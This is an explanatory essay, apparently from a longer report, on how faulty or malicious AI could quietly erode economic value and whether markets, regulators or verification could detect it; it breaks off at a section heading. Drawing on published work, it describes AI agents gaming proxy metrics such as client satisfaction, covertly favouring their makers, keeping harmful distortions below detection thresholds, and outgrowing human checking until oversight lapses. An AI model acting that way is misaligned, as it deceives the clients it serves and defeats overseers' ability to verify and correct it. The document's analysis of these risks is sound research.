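# How a faulty or malicious AI could damage an economy unnoticed, and how monitoring could catch it

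## What undetected economic damage is

Undetected economic damage is a loss of money or output that nobody notices in time to stop it. An AI system can cause it by managing money a little worse than it should. Suppose an AI runs a $10 billion investment fund and earns 0.5 percentage points a year less than a sound system would have, a shortfall of $50 million a year. If the sound system would have made 7% in an ordinary year, the clients get 6.5%, and in most years their statements show a gain. The fund's accounts are correct, but the missing $50 million doesn't appear in them because they record what the fund earned, not what a sound system would have earned. If the fund has 100,000 clients with $100,000 each, each client earns $500 a year less. If they all leave their money in for 20 years at those rates, the fund reaches $35.2 billion instead of $38.7 billion.

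Undetected economic damage is a counterfactual loss, the difference between what happened and what would have happened under a sound system. Visible harm is a death, injury or loss that someone notices soon after it happens and can trace to a cause, as when faulty trading software lost the US broker Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012. A counterfactual loss gives nobody a reason to look for a fault. To find the loss, someone has to estimate what a sound system would have earned.

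How long the loss can continue depends on two delays. Feedback delay is the time before a decision's result shows whether it was a good one. This takes seconds for a price that a customer accepts or refuses, and years for a mortgage. Detection lag is the time from the start of a fault to its discovery, and it can be much longer than the feedback delay. The fund's returns come in daily, but it can take decades to distinguish a difference of half a percentage point from luck.

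A suboptimal AI does worse than a sound available alternative because of an error or a poor objective, without any aim to harm. The fund's system might, for example, trade too often and lose the half point in fees. A malicious AI works against the people it serves, either because someone made it do so or because it learned goals that differ from theirs. It could cost the clients the same half point by buying at slightly worse prices from a dealer that its maker owns, and their statements would look the same.

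An AI can learn goals that differ from its owner's even when nobody intends harm. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, the economists Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare this problem to an incomplete contract, because a designer cannot write down the right reward for every situation. Even a system that optimizes well may therefore pursue something the designer did not intend.

Damage of this kind comes with "no human losses" in two senses. Nobody dies or gets hurt, and the people who become poorer don't notice. The client with $106,500 at the end of the year never sees the $107,000 they would otherwise have had.

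Half a point on one fund hardly registers in a national economy, but a small drag on the whole economy adds up. An economy that grows 2.0% a year reaches 2.69 times its starting size after 50 years. At 1.8% it reaches 2.44 times, which is about 9% less. In the first year the gap is only 0.2% of output, smaller than many of the corrections that statisticians later make to a year's growth figure. And at no point would the people in the slower economy see a decline. Their economy would still have more than doubled. (The 0.2 points are an illustration of the arithmetic, not an estimate of what AI does.)

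### Four ways damage stays out of sight

Some damage is spread across so many people that none of them loses enough to have a reason to act. A pricing system that overcharges 20 million households by 10 cents on each weekly shop takes about $104 million a year from them. Each household loses $5.20 a year, which is less than it would cost to discover the overcharge.

Other damage appears late. An AI that approves 30-year mortgages may lend to people who will struggle to repay. Its results can still look good for the first few years, with many new loans and few defaults, because weak borrowers often manage the early payments. By the time they default, the AI will have been approving loans by the same rule for years.

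Economic damage can also include gains that never happen. For example, an AI that picks start-ups for an investor might turn down a company that would have built a cheaper battery. The founders take jobs elsewhere, and nobody misses the battery because it never existed. Hadfield and Koh summarise a model by Liang in which "AI clones" search for a match on people's behalf among an unlimited number of candidates, but each clone represents its person slightly wrongly. When a good match depends on many traits, these small errors do so much damage that people would do better to meet just two candidates in person. Someone who accepts the clone's choice never meets the candidate who would have suited them better.

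Undetected damage can also take the form of tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss that doesn't appear in the records until it happens. Suppose an AI sells disaster insurance too cheaply. It collects $10 million a year in premiums and has a 1 in 20 chance each year of paying out $400 million, so on average it loses $10 million a year. But there is about a 60% chance that it will go ten years without a payout, and its books would then show a profit of $100 million.

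One system can cause damage in several of these ways at once. The fund's clients miss out on a gain, and the loss is spread thinly across 100,000 of them. If the fund's AI also sold insurance against a market crash, the premiums could cover the half-percentage-point shortfall for years, and the fund would look better than a sound one.

### Why complex markets hide it

Economic damage from an AI system can go undetected because many causes act on a market at once. If a fund's return falls from 9% to 6%, its managers can point to interest rates, an election or the oil price, and each explanation may be partly true. Prices are also noisy, so a small steady loss is hard to see among swings many times its size. And nobody can rerun the same year with a sound system managing the fund to compare the results, as medical researchers compare treated patients with those given a placebo.

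Small losses spread across an economy are hard to detect mainly because they are lost in the normal variation of economic data. Damage that appears late is hard to trace because so much else has changed in the meantime that there are always other possible causes. Missed gains, and an added risk of a crash that happened not to occur this decade, would show up only in a comparison with a second economy that was identical except for the AI's fault.

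A buyer who suspects a bad deal can compare the price with what everyone else paid, but this check can miss mistakes that many AI buyers share. An AI that shops for people has an imperfect picture of what they want, so it will sometimes buy the wrong goods, as a person might. According to Hadfield and Koh, prices still reflect what people want if each buyer is small relative to the market and the AIs' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But if many AI buyers share a bias, such as favoring one marketplace, or if a third party manipulates them, their mistakes shift prices. Comparing an AI's purchases with the market price then won't reveal the mistake, because the market price contains it too.

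Bad choices by AI buyers do not always leave consumers worse off, though. Hadfield and Koh also describe a model by Dai and Koh in which distorted AI choices push prices down, and consumers can gain more from the lower prices than they lose from the mistakes. An analyst who finds that AI buyers choose badly therefore also needs to measure the effect on prices before concluding that consumers lost overall.

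### An early statement of the problem

AI agents are AI systems that carry out a series of actions, such as purchases or trades, with little direction between them. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) wrote that the harm agents do may be "delayed and diffuse". By diffuse they meant, roughly, hard to observe and most apparent in aggregate across many cases. Harm can be delayed when an agent is given a goal that lies far in the future, and diffuse when agents are used widely in complex processes. Such harm, they warned, "may require sustained attention over long periods of time even to notice".

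Their example is a hiring agent whose task is to keep finding the people who will contribute most to a company over the long term. The agent screens applications, holds interviews, makes the decisions and later analyses how well its own hires perform. A bias in such a system could be hard to identify and become deeply entrenched, and its worst effects might be visible only to someone who compared many companies. The example also includes a counterfactual loss in the strict sense, because the company never learns how the rejected candidates would have done.

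Chan and colleagues also warned that agents could subtly benefit their developers, much as large online platforms favour their own products. All the harms they described were possibilities, and they noted that the agents of the time sometimes struggled with simple tasks. They called for long-term tracking of how much people use agents and for what.

### How far AI agents act on their own today

At the end of 2026, tracking of AI's role in economic decisions is patchy, and most of the numbers come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. The available data suggests that AI advises on many economic decisions but makes relatively few of them alone.

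For finance, the best evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK financial regulator. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that about 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents but only 2% had deployed any with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting planned deployments. The firms reported these figures themselves, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the detailed findings mostly rest on 105 full responses and describe only the firms that took part.

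Large trading firms are also cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article relaying Financial Times reporting. The traders in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expect to keep their work for a while. They cite the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

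Small investors have more freedom to hand over control. Robinhood, a US broker, opened trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers at the end of September 2026 (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). According to the company, more than 150,000 customers had already opened agent accounts through an earlier, more technical tool, and agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. That is about 200 transactions per account per day, so the count may well include more than completed trades.

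Agent accounts still hold only about 0.06% of the money on Robinhood's platform. On its October earnings call, the company reported over $250 million in these accounts, out of nearly $400 billion on the whole platform (reproduced in Chinese in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026).

Robinhood's terms are perhaps more informative than its volumes. *Robinhood bringt KI-Agenten ins Depot* (Hammer, 2026) reports that customers approve each trade by default but can switch approval off, although Roberts describes approval as opt-in. The customer bears all the risk, and Robinhood states that it does not control, monitor or check the agents. Customers therefore have to find out for themselves if an agent underperforms by half a percentage point a year.

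Shoppers also take advice from AI more readily than they let it buy for them. Salesforce, which sells AI agents to retailers, surveyed more than 2,500 consumers in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. The Greek Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Salesforce* (2026) reported that 31% had tried a personal agent, but only 19% of those users had used one at the payment stage, and 73% of consumers were not ready to trust one with their card details. A Salesforce analyst said in KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge* that only about 8% of shoppers have let an agent buy something for them.

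Much larger figures have been published, but they measure something else. IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026) reports Salesforce's forecast that AI and agents would "influence" 21% of online sales worldwide in Cyber Week, the shopping days around Black Friday. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to US shopping sites from AI services rose 91% in a year. Adobe doesn't give their share of all visits or revenue, as Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) points out, so their scale is unknown. Adobe's data also don't show how often an AI runs a whole purchase. etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) reports that automated shopping agents still trigger far fewer orders than human buyers do.

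Hadfield and Koh write that algorithms already drive price setting on digital platforms, though they give no figure for the share of prices. They also cite experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and real-world evidence from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. A small increase in what drivers pay per litre is a good example of thinly spread damage.

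So an AI that runs a $10 billion fund alone would be unusual today. But recommendations are common, and a person who follows a poor one suffers the same counterfactual loss as one whose agent placed the order. Recommendations may also be less independent of one another than they look, because firms that rent the same model can easily share its mistakes. Lewis Silkin notes that in the UK survey, the three largest suppliers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of relationships with such suppliers.

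### Four views on whether anyone would find out

- Markets and existing checks find bad systems, because clients leave funds that lag, rivals win business from firms that buy badly, and auditors and regulators pick up much of the rest.
- Hidden losses build up wherever AI does more work than people can afford to check.
- A malicious AI would stay unnoticed, since it could keep each theft or distortion below the level at which anyone investigates.
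- Calm markets are themselves a poor sign, because a system that takes on tail risk earns steady profits right up to the day of the large loss.

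## The case that markets and existing checks find bad systems

When an AI system loses money, the people who bear the loss usually want to know why. Supporters of this view accept that AI systems may be faulty, but they expect the faults to reduce operators' profits, drive away customers or lead to lawsuits until somebody repairs the systems or shuts them down.

### Who has a reason to look

The company that runs a faulty system often suffers first. A supermarket chain might spend 70% of its revenue on stock and keep 3% as profit. If its purchasing AI pays 1% too much for its stock, the chain loses 0.7% of revenue, which is almost a quarter of its profit. The managers may not know what is wrong, but they will want to explain a fall of that size.

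Customers can leave even when the company sees nothing wrong. The household that loses $5.20 a year to a grocer's pricing system won't spend an evening comparing receipts, but an AI agent could do it for almost nothing. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents will make searching so easy that buyers steadily move to better offers. Companies could then earn less from customers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't suit how much they call. The paper also predicts strong demand for information about how well the agents themselves perform, which would help people drop a poor one.

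They also give reasons for doubt. Many economists once predicted that the internet would eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't. Sellers may respond to capable agents by making their prices harder to compare. And an agent supplied by a shopping platform may steer purchases to benefit the platform, so customers may not be able to rely on it to catch overcharging.

Rivals can profit from a faulty system. Suppose a fund's AI always buys the same shares in the last ten minutes of the day, whatever the price. Other traders learn to buy them earlier and sell them to the fund at a markup. This makes the fault more expensive but easier to notice. Similarly, an insurer whose AI underprices flood cover will attract the owners of the houses most likely to flood.

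If the company's shares trade on an exchange, short sellers have a reason to investigate too. They borrow shares, sell them and profit if they buy them back for less. An investor who suspects that a lender's AI approves bad loans can therefore make money by proving it in public. But the research is expensive, so it only pays when the share price is likely to fall a long way.

Auditors check a company's accounts and can press it to admit that its assets are worth less than it paid. They don't normally ask whether a better system would have earned more. Insurers see claims from many clients, so they may notice that one product is failing at several companies, and they can raise premiums or refuse cover. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over logs and internal messages that customers wouldn't otherwise see. Employees can report faults they know about, sometimes for money. The US Securities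 and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays qualifying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million.

The case doesn't depend on any one group catching everything. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that no single group detected most of them. Employees, journalists and industry regulators all played a large part. The study could only include frauds that somebody had found, so it doesn't show how many stayed hidden.

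### Hayek's argument about knowledge

The economist Hayek (1945) gave the classic reason to doubt that a well-staffed regulator is better placed to find faults than this loose crowd. He argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the knowledge an economy needs never exists in one place. Much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ship has empty space or which machine is standing idle. Statistics can't capture this knowledge well, because statisticians have to group together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

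Prices let people benefit from this scattered knowledge without collecting it. In Hayek's example, a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a profitable new use for it. The few people who know about the change adjust their buying and selling, the price rises, and tens of thousands of other users start to economize. Makers of substitutes adjust too. Almost none of these people need to know why the price rose.

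If Hayek was right that much economic knowledge is dispersed among individuals, the first signs of a faulty AI will often be local. A supplier may receive strange orders, or a borrower may be surprised that the bank approved the loan. A regulator who reads monthly averages would miss both. The supplier can also respond immediately, by asking about the order or charging more for it. Hayek himself was arguing against central planning and didn't discuss how to detect faults.

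The tin example also suggests that markets can respond to a problem without revealing its cause. Tin users use less when the price rises without learning why it rose, and customers can likewise leave a company with a faulty AI without anyone finding the fault. Their leaving limits the damage at that company, but other companies running the same model learn nothing from it.

Economists have recently applied Hayek's argument to AI agents. In a 2026 post on her blog Knowledge Problem, Lynne Kiesling describes profit and loss as a form of error correction and argues that agents don't remove the need for it. She imagines an agent that buys a household's electricity and charges its car overnight. The family wakes up to a lower bill but doesn't know what the agent did or why. They now face Hayek's problem at home, because they have to work out how to tell the agent what they want and how far to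 trust it.

Kiesling points out that people often discover what they want only when they see a result they dislike. Their complaints then provide information the agent's designer couldn't have had in advance. But she warns that owners may understand less about an agent's actions even as its results improve. A family whose bill falls by 10% has little reason to ask whether it could have fallen by 15%.

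She also cites simulations by Imas and Krishnan in which AI agents didn't develop prices on their own. When everyone used agents, congestion reduced welfare by 88%, and adding a price mechanism recovered most of the loss. The result supports Hayek on the value of prices, at least in a simulation, but it also suggests that someone has to build the market institutions this view relies on.

AI could weaken Hayek's argument. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI can turn local know-how into data and process much more of it, which makes central control more practical. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find early evidence largely consistent with this. These changes could make bad systems easier or harder to detect, because head offices would see more but there would be fewer independent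 managers and rivals to notice what they missed.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a broader reason for confidence. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform economies. Companies need time to build products, reorganize work and learn what goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours.

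Slow adoption helps detection because a system has to perform well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many faults to appear during those minor tasks. They also expect companies to keep control of AI for commercial reasons, since "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". The controls they prefer are audits, automatic stops, limits on what a system can access, and monitoring that calls in a person when something unusual happens. They favor these over having a person approve every decision, which they think would usually become a formality or lose out to cheaper methods.

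Because some faults will get through, they argue for resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Their proposals include early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The original essay presented resilience mainly as a defence against catastrophes. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that they should have been clearer about its role in addressing more diffuse risks, which would include the losses discussed here.

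Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of market discipline is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution and the best safety results, pulled ahead. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and was set to close, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They contrast these companies with social media, where harm is very hard to attribute to a recommendation algorithm and neither markets nor regulators have done enough. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. An AI that slightly lowers a pension fund's returns is closer to social media, because no single event would prompt an investigation.

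Narayanan and Kapoor have both kept to their main argument since. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan again said the large effects are decades away. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote, he called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. Robinhood gave every customer access to its trading agents at once, but agent accounts still hold very little of the customers' money, which illustrates the distinction Narayanan and Kapoor draw between availability and use.

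### Rules that apply whoever decides

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that most high-risk industries already have what regulators call technology-neutral rules, which apply whether or not a company uses AI. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. Those rules require firms to aim for good outcomes for ordinary customers, and they make senior managers personally answerable for their areas of the business. A bank therefore can't excuse unfair treatment by blaming a model. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, told its members in 2024 that its rules still applied when they used AI.

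Technology-neutral rules don't go out of date with each new kind of model, and a company can't escape them by calling its AI something else. But a rule about outcomes works only if someone notices a bad outcome. Compensation law has gaps too. Shahidi and colleagues describe the European Union's 2024 product liability directive, which extends to software and its updates, as the most advanced attempt to settle who pays when AI causes harm. The directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not purely financial losses, so clients of a fund that earned half a percentage point too little would have to sue under some other law.

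### Two failures that came to light quickly

Knight Capital handled share orders for other brokers. Before the market opened on August 1, 2012, it had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. On the eighth server, customer orders activated a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program kept buying and selling because it no longer registered when an order was complete. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost more than $460 million.

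The size of the loss revealed the fault. Knight was suddenly holding billions of dollars' worth of shares it had never meant to buy. An automated internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff misread the problem and removed the new software from the seven servers that were working, which made the losses worse. Knight needed a $400 million rescue within days and later merged with a competitor. The SEC fined it $12 million under a general rule on brokers' risk controls.

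If the old program had lost $10,000 a day instead, the loss could easily have disappeared among Knight's ordinary trading results.

Zillow, a US property website, had a slower failure. It began buying houses in 2018 to renovate and resell, and relied partly on algorithms to forecast their prices. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought almost 10,000 houses, many for more than it could expect to resell them for. It stopped making new offers in October and blamed a shortage of workers and suppliers. On November 2, about four months after the quarter began, it announced a $304 million reduction in the value of its houses and said it would close the house-buying business. That business lost $881 million in 2021, and Zillow decided to cut about a quarter of its staff.

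Houses take months to resell, but Zillow had to report expected losses sooner because accounting rules required it to lower the recorded value of any unsold house that it expected to sell for less than its cost. Outsiders could also see the problem. Analysts at the bank KeyBanc compared asking prices with purchase prices for 650 of Zillow's houses and found that the company had listed about two-thirds of them for less than it paid. Zillow's main rival, Opendoor, reported no reduction in the value of its houses on that scale for the same quarter, so it was hard to blame the housing market alone.

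Neither case was purely an AI failure. Knight's program was ordinary software, and shareholders who sued Zillow alleged that its managers had raised the algorithm's offers to win more houses. In both cases, the company lost its own money. If Zillow had instead sold its forecasts to 10,000 families, each family might have overpaid for one house and lived there for years without finding out.

### The cost of too much caution

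Monitoring can cause hidden losses of its own if it delays useful systems. Suppose 100 companies each want to install a purchasing AI, and a regulator makes them wait a year for a review. Ninety-five of the systems are sound and would save $2 million a year each, so the delay costs $190 million. No company's accounts show this loss, because the savings never happened.

The other five systems are faulty and would lose $10 million a year each. If the review catches all five, and the companies would have found the faults themselves after a year, it prevents $50 million in losses and does more harm than good. If the faults would have lasted ten years, it prevents $500 million. The review breaks even if the faults would have lasted just under four years. The case for caution therefore depends heavily on how long faults would otherwise go unnoticed, and supporters of this view expect that time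 to be short.

Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) describes how the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed that it should always have a way to read private messages. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had stayed, nobody could have measured how much business they prevented.

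Their essay is mainly about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it opposes limits on which AI models companies may release. Checking a fund's returns against a benchmark is much less restrictive than such limits, and both authors favor monitoring and transparency. Their objection therefore applies more to slow or blanket approval than to monitoring. They also concede that resilience depends on ordinary policymaking, which they think the US government does badly.

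### What the view needs to be true

Markets and existing checks work only if the loss reaches someone who can recognize it, trace it and act on it. Knight bore its own loss, could see it within minutes and could switch off the servers. Even so, its staff struggled to trace the cause as the losses grew.

The loss from a bad system often falls on someone other than the company using it. A company whose pricing AI overcharges customers makes more profit, so it has an incentive to keep using the system. Competition might not remove such a system, because competitors may have reasons to copy it.

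The clients of the $10 billion fund do bear the loss, but they can't recognize it without a fair comparison, such as the return on a similar fund that doesn't use the same AI.

When a loss appears late, the people who chose the AI may have left before anyone tries to trace the cause. Whoever finds the fault also needs the power to act on it. A client can move to another fund, but that helps little if the new fund uses the same model.

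## The case that unchecked AI work builds up hidden losses

Investors, customers and auditors judge a company largely by numbers such as profit, prices and complaint counts. Companies also reward their AI systems for improving those numbers. People who hold this view worry that AI will produce far more work than anyone can realistically check, so the numbers will keep looking good after the work behind them has got worse.

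### Getting what you measure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made an early version of the argument in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick result shows whether he chose well. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between increasing a person's wealth on paper and increasing their control over resources.

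Easy-to-measure goals are already easier to pursue than hard-to-measure ones. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, since a computer can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that raise the score. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Suppose a bank rewards its advice AI for how satisfied clients say they are. The AI may begin by recommending funds with lower fees, which saves clients money. Later it may discover that clients report more satisfaction when the app opens on a period when their investments gained value, which raises the score without making them any richer.

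The bank could fix this by making the app always show the past twelve months. Christiano expects such fixes to work for a while. But as the systems become more complex, he expects people to find it too hard to work out the next fix themselves, so they will use trial and error for that too, with another easy-to-measure target. He thinks companies would eventually earn their profits mostly by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, and advisers would mislead investors about what their money achieves.

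He also doubts that anyone could pinpoint when things went wrong. People really would get richer for a while, and well-informed observers would disagree about whether the situation was good. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. The systems would pursue the appearance of prosperity as one of their easy-to-measure goals, so signs of prosperity would be weaker evidence that things were going well.

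Salespeople chased targets at their customers' expense long before AI, so the argument depends on how much worse AI makes the problem. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a reply whose author doubts that the scenario is likely enough to worry about, restates the claim as saying that easy-to-measure goals have a much larger advantage with machine learning than with people and their institutions. Christiano gives reasons to expect this but doesn't measure it. He concedes that in the short term the result would look much like corporate lobbying, which societies have long lived with.

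### Why people would stop correcting the systems

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain why people might lose the ability to make these corrections. They argue that the economy serves people fairly well because it depends on them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to labour. People steer companies on purpose when they strike or boycott, but they also do so without trying. A purchasing clerk who notices that a supplier's invoices don't add up protects the company just by doing the job. If an AI takes over from the clerk, the company loses that protection unless someone deliberately replaces it.

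Competition may discourage companies from checking their AI's work. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a serious disadvantage once AI makes better and faster decisions. Suppose two wholesalers each sell $100 million of goods a year and could pay staff $3 million a year to check their AI's purchases. The first pays for the checks and makes a profit of $4 million. The second skips them, cuts its prices by 2% and still makes $5 million. Mistakes in the unchecked purchases will cost it $5 million a year, but only from the fourth year. Until then the second company has lower prices and higher profits, and the first may lose its customers before those losses begin.

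Narayanan and Kapoor expect the opposite, since they think poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. Their account fits mistakes that lose the company money within weeks, because control is then profitable. But a company can do well for a long time without control if the losses come years later or fall on someone else.

Skills may also decline before AI replaces anyone. Companies and workers who expect AI to take over a task have less reason to invest in learning it, and the resulting lack of skill makes AI more necessary. People could also lose influence over the economy while their wealth grows. Kulveit and colleagues warn that strong growth could mask this loss, so a government that tracked output and household income would not notice it.

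By the time people notice the losses, they may not be able to take the work back from AI. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". He thought people would eventually be unable to reverse the change, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, AI systems included, wouldn't want it reversed. On a smaller scale, a wholesaler that dismissed its buyers five years ago can't return to human purchasing in the week it discovers a fault.

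Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how fast any of this would happen, and their full scenario requires AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The full scenario is also far from what the UK finance survey found, which was that only 2% of firms had agents with broad autonomy. But the wholesaler example requires only an AI that can place orders and a mistake that takes three years to show.

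### A model of what people can afford to check

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) puts the argument into equations. For every task in the economy, it compares the cost of having AI do the task with the cost of having a person verify the result. Verifying means checking whether the work meets its real purpose, not just whether it scored well.

In the simple version of the model, the cost to automate a task is

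c_A = i / K_C

where i ranks tasks from 0 (the easiest to automate) to 1 (the hardest), and K_C combines computing power with the knowledge that AI can draw on. A company uses AI when c_A is lower than w, the wage it would otherwise pay. If w is 1 and K_C is 0.5, AI is cheaper for half of all tasks. If K_C doubles, AI is cheaper for practically all of them.

The cost to verify a task is

c_H = w × t_fb / S_nm

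where w is now the wage of the expert who checks the work and t_fb is the feedback delay. S_nm is the expert's stock of experience. The letters "nm" stand for "non-measurable", because this is know-how that nobody has yet turned into data. An experienced loan officer can often tell that an application looks wrong without waiting for the borrower to default.

If it costs $50 to verify a decision whose result appears after a month, it costs $3,000 to verify one whose result appears after five years, even if reading the file takes 20 minutes in both cases. Catalini and colleagues argue that the checker remains responsible until the result is known, so the price has to cover that risk as well as the time spent reading.

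B is the verification budget, the most a company will pay to check a task. With a budget of $1,000, the company would verify the one-month decision but not the five-year one. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to hire expert checkers where failure is costly to the company, as in healthcare or finance. They expect B to collapse where the harm is spread widely and the law is weak.

The two comparisons divide all tasks into four groups, shown here with the authors' names for them.

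| | People can afford to verify it (c_H is below B) | People can't afford to verify it (c_H is at or above B) |
|---|---|---|
| **AI does it more cheaply (c_A is below w)** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **AI doesn't do it more cheaply (c_A is at or above w)** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The first popular AI products were chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code. Catalini and colleagues think these became popular first because a person can check their output in seconds. As companies give AI longer tasks with slower results, more of its work moves into the runaway risk zone. Companies still have a reason to use AI for this work because the savings are immediate.

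The measurability gap is

Δm = m_A − m_H

where m_A is the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people, and m_H is the share that people can afford to verify. The gap is only a rough guide to the danger. Suppose an economy has ten tasks. AI can do seven of them cheaply and people can afford to verify six, but only four tasks are in both groups. The gap is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, yet AI does three of the ten tasks without verification. The authors acknowledge this and say that the unverified tasks drive the risk. They use the gap as a simpler indicator, and the two figures become equal once AI can do everything.

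### How the hidden loss grows

The hidden loss, which the authors call the "Trojan Horse" externality, is

X_A = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L_a

The hidden loss is the amount of AI work that is both unverified and wrong. It depends on the amount of work that AI does, L_a; the share of that work that people verify, s_v; and alignment, τ (tau), which measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the AI's work matches what people intended.

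Suppose AI does 100 units of work, alignment is 0.9 and people verify 60 units, so the verified share, s_v, is 0.6. The hidden loss is 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 4 units. If AI work triples to 300 units but the number of checkers stays the same, people still verify only 60 units. The verified share falls to 0.2 and the hidden loss rises sixfold, to 0.1 × 0.8 × 300 = 24 units, even though alignment is still 0.9.

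The loss grows faster than the work because all 200 extra units go unverified. If the number of checkers had also tripled, they would have verified 180 units and the loss would have been 12. Catalini and colleagues suggest that a company should set a maximum hidden loss and limit its use of AI to stay within it. If this company set its maximum at 4 units and could verify only 60, it would have to stop at 100 units of AI work until it could verify more.

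Alignment can also fall. In the model it decays as the measurability gap widens, and people restore it by spending time on steering and checking. If both stay constant, it settles at

τ* = T_nm / (T_nm + η × Δm)

where T_nm is the share of human time that goes into steering and checking, and η (eta) is how quickly an AI drifts from people's intentions when nobody corrects it. Take a gap of 0.4 and, for illustration, an η of 0.1. If people spend 36% of their time on steering and checking, alignment settles at 0.9. If they spend 16%, it settles at 0.8, and the hidden loss in the example doubles from 24 to 48 units. Cutting back on checking therefore does damage twice, because more mistakes get through and the AI also makes more of them.

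### Why the loss might surface suddenly

Unverified work looks like good work until its results are known. A company may record a saving every month from an AI that signs ten-year supply contracts, and discover only in a shortage that the contracts let suppliers cancel. Catalini and colleagues expect losses from years of such decisions to appear within a short time, when an event unlike anything in the systems' training makes interconnected agents fail together. One of their examples is a hedge fund that builds up the risk of rare, large losses.

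*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar pattern on a larger scale, in which small disruptions gradually weaken a society until one critical event triggers a catastrophe.

The model's equations don't produce this shock. The authors subtract the hidden loss from the economy's capital as it occurs:

change in K_G = Y − C_Y − X_A − δ_K × K_G

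K_G is the capital stock, Y is output, C_Y is what people consume and δ_K is the rate at which capital wears out. X_A takes effect without delay, so a hidden loss of 24 units drains 24 units immediately. The paper's argument for expecting a sudden shock is based on three historical examples and reasoning about feedback delays.

The examples only partly support this claim. Zillow lost money on thousands of houses for the same reason, but accounting rules exposed the loss within about four months. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, automated trading helped to drive US share prices down within minutes. Most of the fall reversed the same afternoon, so it isn't clear that a hidden loss had been building up beforehand. The third example, the failure of the Texas power grid in 2021, is closer to the pattern because years of low prices had hidden a lack of preparation for extreme cold. However, the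 paper attributes the failure to the design of the energy market and doesn't mention AI.

If AI systems made unrelated mistakes that took different lengths of time to cause losses, the losses would emerge gradually. Some mortgages would fail this year and others in 2031, and lenders might treat each year's failures as a normal cost of business. A sudden shock requires a common cause, such as one model that many companies use or a recession that hits all their borrowers at once. Gradual losses might be harder to detect than a sudden shock, because no single year would look unusual.

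### Why the supply of checkers might shrink

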